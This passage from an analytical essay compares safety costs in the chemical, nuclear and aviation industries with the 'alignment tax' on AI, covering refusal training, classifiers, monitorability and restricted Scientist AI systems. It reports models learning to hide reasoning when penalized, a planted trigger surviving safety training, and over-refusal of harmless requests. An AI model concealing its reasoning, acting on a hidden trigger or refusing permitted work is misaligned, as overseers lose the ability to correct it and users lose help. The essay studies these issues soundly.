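Later researchers tried to account for companies having chosen whether to join. In a draft titled *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that King and Lenox's second analysis depended on the few plants that changed status and on unreliable production data. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent, for example, might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used factors that affected a company's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the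 plant under study, and found no average reduction in pollution for a given plant size. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The size of that effect is uncertain, but neither version supports the claim that the program cut pollution.

The evidence on accidents is more favorable to self-regulation. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. Matching members with similar nonmembers lowered the estimate to 0.66. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year. One plausible reason for the difference from pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts attention, while slightly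 higher emissions usually don't.

The program began to require outside certification in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that this requirement had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification should have made it harder for companies to join without changing anything, but an outside auditor may not change much if a bad audit has few consequences.

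Members did gain some protection for their reputations. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its program. But members could get this benefit without reducing their emissions faster than others, so it gave them little reason to do so.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities also feared each other's accidents. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

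A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and reviewing its findings. It watched how people worked and tested operators in simulators instead of going through a checklist.

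INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual meeting, its president revealed every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, though no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant and knew less about two of its coal units (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)).

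The industry's mutual insurer also charged higher premiums to plants with lower grades, and its board would have considered dropping any utility that left INPO.

INPO's power to embarrass managers became clear at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From late 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner did too little, and it was a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

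King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the government regulator the "gorilla in the closet". Rees credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but thought it had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It had fewer members to watch, and regulation limited competition among them, so a utility that spent more on safety rarely lost customers to one that spent less. Safer plants also tended to run more reliably. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

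INPO's direct cost was modest. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to about $950,000 per reactor, probably well under 1 percent of a large reactor's annual revenue. Fixing the problems inspectors found cost more, but utilities would have had to fix many of them anyway.

Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure both fell greatly after the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of the decline INPO caused, because all the utilities joined and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that some inspections were not skeptical enough and that the industry's funding creates a conflict of interest.

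INPO also missed at least one serious danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had failed to learn enough from earlier problems at other reactors.

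The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted oil companies to create a safety institute like the nuclear industry's, but expected this to be harder for them. Drilling sites and equipment vary more than nuclear plants do, and oil companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology. They also worried that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. The commission insisted that any such institute add to government oversight rather than replace it.

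INPO now has trouble recruiting new companies. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member, but Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Another hoped to join, and three more indicated that they might. An established utility could lose income from its reactors if someone else's accident turned the public against nuclear power, while most of these startups have never built a reactor.

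The NRC plans to inspect plants less, partly because its chairman considers the industry's own safety culture extremely strong. If the startups stay out of INPO, that reasoning won't apply to them. Insurers may still persuade them to join, because they use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

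## How large is an alignment tax on the same scales?

Measured alignment taxes range from zero to about half of a model's reasoning score, and those from the newest training methods are near the bottom of that range. Most of these figures come from teaching models to refuse harmful requests, which is a small part of alignment. If a developer could make up for a safety cost by buying more computing, a cost as large as car makers' would put it about half a month behind a rival that paid nothing. An increase like that in nuclear construction costs would put it about five months behind.

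### Reasoning lost to safety training

Canale (2026) recounts in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that training InstructGPT on human feedback lowered its scores on some standard language tests, and that OpenAI greatly reduced the drop by mixing in some of the original training. Canale also cites a later study, which found that human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) less capable but improved larger ones.

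Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, reopened the question. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed thought in one version and a long chain of thought in the other, which used a dataset called SafeChain.

Training on the short refusals cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4 percent to 0.8 percent. But average accuracy on mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent the underlying model scored before any reasoning training. Training on the longer refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8 percent of the time. Either kind of training took less than 15 minutes on eight chips, so the alignment tax was almost entirely lost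 performance.

Later methods do much better. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that training a model to copy fixed examples disturbs the whole answer, although the decision to comply or refuse usually comes in the first few words. In their method, the model writes its own answers, and a frozen copy of the model, given an extra safety instruction, corrects them. The corrections are largest at the words where the two differ.

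Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead adjust the training steps. At each step they calculate the change to the model that would most improve safety, *s*, and the change that would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product *s·r* is negative, they replace *s* with:

*s* − (*s·r* ÷ *r·r*) *r*

This removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. It fully protects reasoning only when the training steps are very small, so the model can still gradually lose some reasoning ability over a long training run.

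| Model | Safety training | Reasoning score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | Long refusals | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Self-correction | 51.7 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-correction | 84.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Adjusted steps | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Adjusted steps | 73.4 | 73.8 |

*The first two rows come from Huang and colleagues, the next two from Fu and colleagues, and the last two from Sun and colleagues. Each study averaged different tests, and the last one included general knowledge, so scores are comparable only within a row.*

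The improvement in Qwen3-8B is weak evidence that safety training helps reasoning. It came entirely from two coding tests, while the model's scores on three mathematics and science tests fell slightly. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

A model can also become less useful without losing its reasoning ability. The 7B model in the table refused 48 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 5 percent before the training. When Sun and colleagues added harmless examples, the figure fell to 22 percent.

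Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They put sensitive but harmless questions to both in six languages and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one often gave less practical detail, a loss that refusal rates don't capture.

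*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The s1.1-32B results support this, since the choice of training examples alone changed the tax from 7 points to 31. None of these studies tested whether a highly capable system would pursue goals its developer never intended, and preventing that could impose a far larger tax than teaching it to refuse.

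### Filters, monitors and transparent models

Some safety measures mainly require more computing. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block conversations that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that screens every conversation by reusing calculations the main model has already made, which takes very little extra computing. Only suspicious conversations go on to a check that takes more.

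The new system refuses 0.05 percent of traffic. It costs about a fortieth as much as an intermediate design, which cost about 50 percent more than the first version. That implies an overhead of roughly 1 percent. Protection also improved. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a single technique that got the new system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

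OpenAI researchers have described a "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up to keep a model's written reasoning useful for detecting bad behavior. Baker and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalizing a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them. A developer may therefore have to avoid training on the reasoning directly and give up some improvement as a result.

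Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described another form of alignment tax in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing overall. How much more depends on which models and settings the developer compares, so no single percentage describes this tax.

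Making the model itself transparent takes much more computing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models in which as few as one in 1,000 internal connections was active. The part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability, so researchers could trace how it worked. But the paper calls such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reported that they still need substantially more computing than ordinary models.

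Developers might be able to afford expensive safeguards if they used them only for dangerous actions. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that making one action in 1,000 cost 100 times as much raises the total cost by only about 10 percent. But it is hard to recognize the dangerous actions in advance, and Boeing failed to do so with MCAS.

### Non-agentic AI

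There is almost no evidence about the cost of non-agentic AI, meaning systems built to answer or predict instead of pursuing goals by acting in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contains the best-known proposal, a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence but no goals and few means of acting. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires all three, but acknowledges that agency could still emerge in unexpected ways.

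Nobody appears to have published measurements comparing a Scientist AI with an agent of similar intelligence. The cost would depend heavily on how people used it. If a developer kept its agents and had a Scientist AI check their proposed actions, the main expense would be running a second system. If the Scientist AI replaced the agents, customers would lose the work those agents do, and extra computing might not replace it.

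### What developers spend on safety

Leading AI developers do not appear to publish audited figures for their safety spending. OpenAI made the clearest commitment in July 2023, when it promised its new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. That was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 percent.

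OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led it with Ilya Sutskever, said as he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the share of compute it was promised.

The same month, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, a fixed share would grow with the budget, but it would need a strict definition of safety spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could get much closer to a third by relabeling work it already does. This is the baseline problem again, and AI has no equivalent of NHTSA's records of which cars already had air bags.

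### How much should society be willing to pay?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much people should give up now to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, roughly 180 times an average person's annual consumption. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

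Jones's main case makes four further assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Every sum equal to one year's GDP halves whatever removable risk is left.
- People care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

If society spends a share *s* of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is:

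1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10*s*))

People should keep spending to reduce the risk until another dollar spent that way is worth no more to them than a dollar of ordinary consumption. In this case, they reach that point at 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Ten years of spending at that rate adds up to 1.58 times annual GDP, and it cuts the removable risk from 0.5 percent to 0.17 percent and the total risk to 0.67 percent.

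The best amount to spend falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people place a modest value on future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

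The weakest assumption is about how well spending works. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk, so Jones uses a wide range instead of an estimate. His conclusion that society should spend far more than it does now is more reliable than any particular percentage. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is about eight times what car safety equipment cost Americans in 2019.

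It would be hard to spend that much on safety research alone, but society could also accept slower or less capable AI, which is the form a large alignment tax would take. Jones's figures suggest that even a very large tax could be worthwhile for society. They don't show that a company would accept one voluntarily, because a company that moves quickly keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk.

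### Converting a cost into a delay

AI developers compete largely on time, so it helps to express a safety cost as a delay. Suppose a safe system needs *k* times as much effective compute as an unsafe system of the same ability. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms that get more out of it. If a developer's effective compute grows *g*-fold every year, it will have *k* times as much after *t* years, when *gᵗ* = *k*. Solving for *t* gives:

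Lag in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

A developer that spent 9.2 percent of its budget on safety, the same share that safety makes up of an average car's price, would have 90.8 percent left for everything else. To spend as much on everything else as a rival that spent nothing on safety, it would need 1 ÷ 0.908, or about 1.10, times the rival's budget.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, and that algorithms improve about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives a *g* of 12 to 15. The table also shows a *g* of 4, roughly what would remain if algorithms stopped improving.

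| Safety cost | *k* | Lag if *g* = 4 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety equipment (9.2% of the budget) | 1.10 | 0.8 months | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A third of the budget, as Bengio and colleagues proposed | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| The 1962 drug law's probable effect in its first decade | 2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Nuclear plants under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, compared with earlier ones | 2.8 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
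| A tenfold cost | 10 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 10.2 |

*All lags are in months. Safety rules caused only part of the nuclear increase.*

The lag grows slowly as the cost rises. Going from a car-sized cost to a tenfold one adds less than a year if *g* is 10. Faster growth shortens the lag, but only by 15 percent if *g* rises from 10 to 15.

The formula can also convert a delay into an equivalent increase in costs. If *g* is 10, a 16-month government review, the average for a new drug, would set a developer back as much as multiplying its costs by 22. A rule that makes developers spend heavily but lets them work quickly could therefore set them back less than a cheap test with a long wait for the result.

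These figures depend on two large assumptions. One is that the cost of computing rises in proportion to the amount bought. A shortage of chips or electricity could keep a developer from buying 2.8 times as much at any reasonable price. The other is that more computing can make up for whatever performance is lost to safety measures, which is doubtful for a system that isn't allowed to act at all.

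The formula also treats *g* as fixed. If AI systems do much of a developer's research, a less capable system will slow work on the next one, and the developer will fall further behind than the table shows.

### A tax that changes with capability

If *k* stays constant, the safe developer's lag does too. If *k* instead doubled every year and *g* were 10, the lag would grow by 3.6 months a year. The size of the tax today therefore matters less than how it changes as AI improves.

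The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed treating the tax as a function of capability. For each level of capability, he would compare the safety work developers must have done to keep the risk acceptably low with the work they have put into capability. Some safety problems need little further work once solved. Builders, for example, can use fire-resistant materials in ever larger buildings. Others, such as computer security, grow with the technology. Many combine the two, needing a large effort at first and a smaller one afterwards.

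Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to rise to a peak and then fall. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, so the tax needed to prevent one is low. By the time AI is vastly more capable than people, researchers will probably have found reliable ways to build it safely. He places the peak between these stages, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI may by then have automated research on capability faster than research on safety, partly because progress in capability is easier to measure.

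He is not very confident about where the peak lies, and no experiment can yet test it. But the idea changes what coordination would have to achieve. If the tax starts at the level of car safety, rises to tenfold and then falls back, then with a *g* of 10 a safe developer would go from half a month behind to a year behind, and then recover. An agreement that worked at first could collapse at the peak, when the danger was greatest.

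Canale has tried to measure how the effort needed for safety grows with the size of a model, assuming that effort is proportional to size raised to some power. If the total budget grows in proportion to size, safety takes a shrinking share of it when the power is below 1 and a growing share when the power is above 1.

Using published data on small text classifiers, Canale found that the computing needed to defend them against attacks grew as model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. In a second study, of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed and about zero for correcting false answers. These results are encouraging, but the exponents rose toward 1 among the larger models.

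Canale also shows why small models can be a poor guide to the safety costs of larger ones. Suppose a developer spends 10 percent of its budget on safety, with 9 points going to a problem whose cost grows as model size to the power of 0.5 and 1 point to a problem whose cost grows as model size to the power of 1.2. When its models and budget are 1,000 times as large, safety takes about 4 percent of the budget. When they are a million times as large, it takes 16 percent, nearly all of it for the second problem.

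The alignment tax couldn't be measured where training failed to fix the problem. Canale planted a hidden trigger that made the models misbehave. Training quickly removed the behavior when he knew the trigger, but when he didn't, the behavior survived ordinary safety training in four of the five model sizes he tested.

How developers respond to cheaper computing also depends on whether safety gets harder as capability grows. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes an economic model, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. If the competitors are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer when extra spending on both raises safety faster than performance, and less safe otherwise. In the model, safety can be especially poor when one developer has a small lead, because those just behind may cut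 safety to catch up.

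## Does losing capability differ from paying a compliance cost?

Losing capability can be harder for an industry to accept than paying more, because customers can't always pay to get back a function the product has lost. Some industries have accepted such losses. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban has lasted more than 50 years. But few people flew on supersonic airliners, while many customers already use AI systems that work on their own.

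### The objection

A safer car usually costs more but still does what its buyer wants, whereas a safer AI system might be unable to. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to move its accounts to new software over a long weekend, with nobody supervising. If the system can only answer questions, it could explain each step, but employees would have to do the work themselves, whatever the developer charged.

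One way to measure a capability penalty is by the discount a customer would need to accept the restricted product. Suppose an AI agent's work is worth $1,000 to a company, and a restricted system needs six hours of help from a $50-an-hour employee to do the same work. The restricted system is then worth $700 to the company. The $300 penalty works much like a compliance cost, because the company can pay someone to supply what is missing. If no employee is available and the work can't wait, the restricted system is worth nothing to the company, which won't buy it at any discount.

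So the simplest version of the objection is that safer AI may be a worse product, not a more expensive one. There are three others:

- A small lead in capability may win most of the market.
- AI systems help develop their successors, so a developer with weaker systems may fall further and further behind.
- The most capable systems also bring military and political power, which governments may refuse to give up.

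### Capability that people have given up

Safety equipment made cars heavier, and patients lost whatever drugs companies stopped developing after 1962. Both losses persisted, probably because they were hard to notice. Drivers noticed the ignition interlock when their cars wouldn't start, and Congress soon ended the requirement.

The ban on supersonic flight is the clearest case of a government forbidding a capability outright. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. According to NASA, the government began flying military jets over American cities in 1956 to study the effects, and many residents disliked the noise and rattling windows. In surveys during tests over Oklahoma City in 1964, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. In May 1968 a fighter jet flew faster than sound 50 feet above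 the Air Force Academy, blowing out 200 windows and injuring a dozen people. That summer Congress told the FAA to write standards for sonic booms, and the ban took effect on April 27, 1973.

The ban was therefore about noise, not danger to passengers. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. The agency banned supersonic speeds because it had no way to regulate the noise.

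The Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* suggests that the government banned overland supersonic flight to save face. Congress had canceled an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the ban closed most of the American market to the British-French Concorde. National pride may have helped the ban pass, but according to NASA, the FAA had formally proposed it before Congress canceled the American project.

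Travelers gave up faster flights across the country. The Mercatus Center, a research group critical of the ban, says an aircraft flying at about twice the speed of sound could fly from New York to Los Angeles in two hours, saving at least three. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* puts the saving at about one hour. Concorde's makers lost potential sales, though many other countries also restricted the plane. They sold only 14, all to the British and French state airlines. American manufacturers had little to lose by then, because their own supersonic project had already ended.

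### Did the ban last because it cost so little?

Concorde did badly even where it could fly at full speed. The Congressional Research Service reports that it used almost three times as much fuel per passenger mile as ordinary airliners. Tickets cost about twice the normal first-class fare, and many flights were less than half full. In the first five years British Airways lost £10.4 million on Concorde and Air France lost £36.7 million, although their governments had written off the development costs. The American ban never applied over the open ocean, yet no successor has entered service between London and New York since Concorde retired in 2003.

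The ban itself made supersonic aircraft less valuable, because with fewer routes, manufacturers had fewer sales to cover the cost of a new design. A large overland market might have paid for a more efficient second generation. Still, Concorde's high fuel use and empty seats suggest that the ban lasted mainly because the lost capability was worth little at the time.

Pressure to lift the ban grew once companies had something to sell. In 2016 and 2017 Virgin Group and Japan Airlines took options on 30 aircraft that the startup Boom planned to build. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to review every two years whether to end the ban. In February 2025 Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, and in June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban.

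The FAA's 2026 proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. A sonic boom's pressure at the surface could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with nearly 2 pounds for Concorde. An aircraft can meet this limit by flying only a little faster than sound, at a height where the atmosphere bends the shock waves upward before they reach the ground. An aircraft as loud as Concorde would still have to slow down over land.

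The repeal is not complete. In March 2026, the House passed a bill to end the ban (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls’ Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026), and a Senate committee approved it in July (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee*, 2026). Public comment on the FAA's proposal closed on August 17, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the ban as still in force later that month. The FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Its deadline for final noise standards is June 2027.

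AI regulators would face a problem like the FAA's in 1973. Nobody can yet measure how much autonomy is safe, so a cautious rule might have to limit autonomy itself, and regulators could relax it once they could measure the danger directly. But a breach would be much harder to detect, since an AI agent that ignores its limits doesn't produce anything as noticeable as a sonic boom.

The bigger difference is that customers already have AI agents. Taking them away would resemble the interlock more than the supersonic ban. A limit on a type of system not yet released would be more likely to last, because customers wouldn't lose anything they were used to.

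### Could a restricted AI system compete?

Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is a useful test case because it would deliberately give up a great deal of capability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system with one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Developers would train the system to explain the world, not to imitate or please people. Like an inherently safer chemical process, it is meant to remove a hazard instead of guarding against it.

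The paper proposes three uses: helping human scientists, checking AI agents' actions, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. The loss of capability differs greatly among them. A scientist who wants a hypothesis and an experimental design may lose little, because people can run the experiment, but a customer who wants the weekend accounting job done would lose almost everything.

Now suppose the Scientist AI only checks an agent's actions. The agent tries to delete some old files, and the company allows only actions with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. The Scientist AI estimates the chance at 1 in 500, so the system blocks the deletion. In his 2026 talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio again suggested using such systems to monitor agents that people don't trust.

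The capability penalty then depends on false alarms. If a job takes 1,000 actions and the monitor blocks one in every 1,000 harmless actions, it has a 63 percent chance of interrupting the job at least once. If it blocks one in every 100,000, the chance falls to 1 percent. An agent can therefore work alone for days only if its monitor very rarely blocks harmless actions.

Some customers might prefer a restricted system even without a rule. Imagine a task worth $1,000 that an unsupervised agent completes correctly 95 percent of the time. A restricted system working with an employee succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, but the employee's time costs $100. If a failure does damage of *L* dollars, the average value of each option, before paying for the AI, is:

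Agent: $950 − 0.05*L*

Restricted system: $895 − 0.005*L*

The restricted system is the better choice when a failure costs more than about $1,200, which could include a lot of work in medicine, law and engineering. But if the agent improves to 99 percent reliability, the restricted system is better only when a failure costs more than $19,000. The market for restricted systems could therefore shrink as agents become more reliable. Customers also count only the damage they expect to pay for, so they might buy a very reliable agent that still endangered everyone else.

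Critics doubt that the Scientist AI would be competitive even at science. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best way to learn about the world is to actively seek out information, so Bengio's team would always trail laboratories that let their systems explore. The post also argues that data alone often can't reveal causes. People who take a medicine may be sicker than people who don't, for example, but it takes a trial to find out whether the medicine made them ill.

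A reader replied that an AI system could learn a lot about causes by assuming that they come before effects and that people usually describe them correctly. The system could also learn from experiments that people have already run, and suggest new ones. This answers the claim that it couldn't learn about causes at all, but not the point about speed, because a system that waits for people to run each experiment will learn more slowly than one that runs its own.

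Other critics question whether the proposal would be safe enough to justify the lost capability. A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. A defender replied that the danger is a matter of degree, and that training a system on the results of long sequences of real-world actions is more likely to produce a dangerous agent than training it on the answers themselves.

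The paper concedes that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. That would restore much of the missing capability and much of the danger. Customers who wanted an agent would have a strong reason to do this, so a rule would need to cover how people use the system as well as how developers train it.

### When a small lead wins the market

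In some markets, a slightly better product takes most of the sales. *The Economics of Superstars* (Sherwin Rosen, 1981) explains that this happens when buyers strongly prefer the best and one seller can serve a huge number of them at little extra cost, as a popular singer can with recordings. AI partly fits this. A slightly better system may be worth far more to someone using it to trade shares or win a lawsuit, but each answer uses computing power, so the leader may not have enough chips to serve everyone.

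If a rule covers every developer, none of them gains a lead by being less safe, but the reward for cheating can be much larger when the rule limits capability than when it only adds a cost. Suppose five developers each sell $20 billion of AI services a year. If safety costs 6 percent of sales, a developer that secretly avoids the cost saves $1.2 billion. If the rule instead limits capability, and a developer that breaks it triples its sales to $60 billion, it gains $20 billion, assuming half of the additional sales are profit. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty needed to deter cheating would have to exceed $12 billion for the compliance cost and $200 billion for the capability limit.

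That kind of cheating would be hard to hide, though, because a developer could gain customers only by showing them what its system could do. The drug industry also shows that a rule can survive even when the reward for breaking it is large, if a regulator controls entry to the market.

Winner-take-most competition is therefore mainly a reason to apply the rule to every rival and enforce it strictly. Such competition is a much more serious problem if the rule doesn't cover some developers. Cheating is also easier to hide when a developer uses a forbidden system only for its own research.

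### When a lag compounds

A lag doesn't necessarily grow once AI systems help with AI research, though people often assume it will. Suppose a safe developer is three months behind an unrestricted rival. The rival's research speeds up first, but the safe developer gets the same help three months later, when its own systems become equally capable, so the lag stays at three months.

The lag does grow if safe systems contribute less to research than equally capable unsafe ones, as they might if a person had to approve each experiment. In the table, both developers start three months behind, but such restrictions slow the second developer's research by 20 percent, an invented figure. The rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the middle rate used earlier to convert costs into delays.

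| Years from now | Constant lag | Rival's advantage in effective compute | Growing lag | Rival's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 1.8 times | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 3 months | 1.8 times | 5.4 months | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.8 times | 10.2 months | 7.1 times |
| 5 | 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 months | 17.8 times |

Even a constant lag matters more if progress speeds up. If the rival's effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, anyone three months behind would have less than a third as much.

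None of the older industries had this problem to the same degree. Air bags, for example, didn't make a car less useful for designing the next one. But a safe AI developer falls further and further behind only if its rivals don't follow the rule, and it can partly catch up by learning from their published research. If all developers follow the rule, progress slows for everyone.

A developer could avoid the slowdown by selling restricted systems and using unrestricted ones for its own research. That would leave some of the most dangerous systems running inside the company, so a rule that covered only products on sale would not apply to them.

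### Military and political power

The fourth version of the objection concerns national power and has the least to do with customers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that countries competing for military supremacy have a clear reason to develop military AI, and that competition favors more autonomous systems. The paper compares this with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments risked nuclear war in pursuit of an advantage. Countries could also gain power through the economy. Bengio warned that Canadian companies would probably lose out if only the United States and China had the most powerful AI, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*.

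Governments have often exempted their own forces from safety regulation. The ban on supersonic flight applied only to civil aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license the navy's reactors. A similar exemption for AI would be more dangerous, since it could cover the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

Fear of falling behind can weaken civilian rules too. Representative Troy Nehls said his bill to end the supersonic ban would ensure that the United States "doesn’t fall behind our foreign adversaries in aviation innovation", although no foreign airline was flying supersonic passenger jets at the time.

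Arms control is a closer comparison. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check, though the treaty collapsed in 2019. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after signing it. Governments can give up military capability, but they need good evidence that their rivals are doing the same.

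### What would settle the question?

The argument about military power still holds, because no domestic safety rule addresses it. The argument about compounding lags also holds where a restriction slows research and doesn't bind some rivals. Whether customers would accept a less capable product depends on how much they value autonomy, which developers could measure.

A developer could offer the same model in two versions, one that works alone and one that asks for approval before important steps, and randomly vary the price difference. The discount at which half of customers chose the supervised version would measure the lost capability in money, so it could be compared with a compliance cost. A discount of 10 percent would be close to what car buyers pay for safety equipment. If most customers refused the supervised version even when it was free, a limit on autonomy would probably meet the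 same resistance as the interlock.

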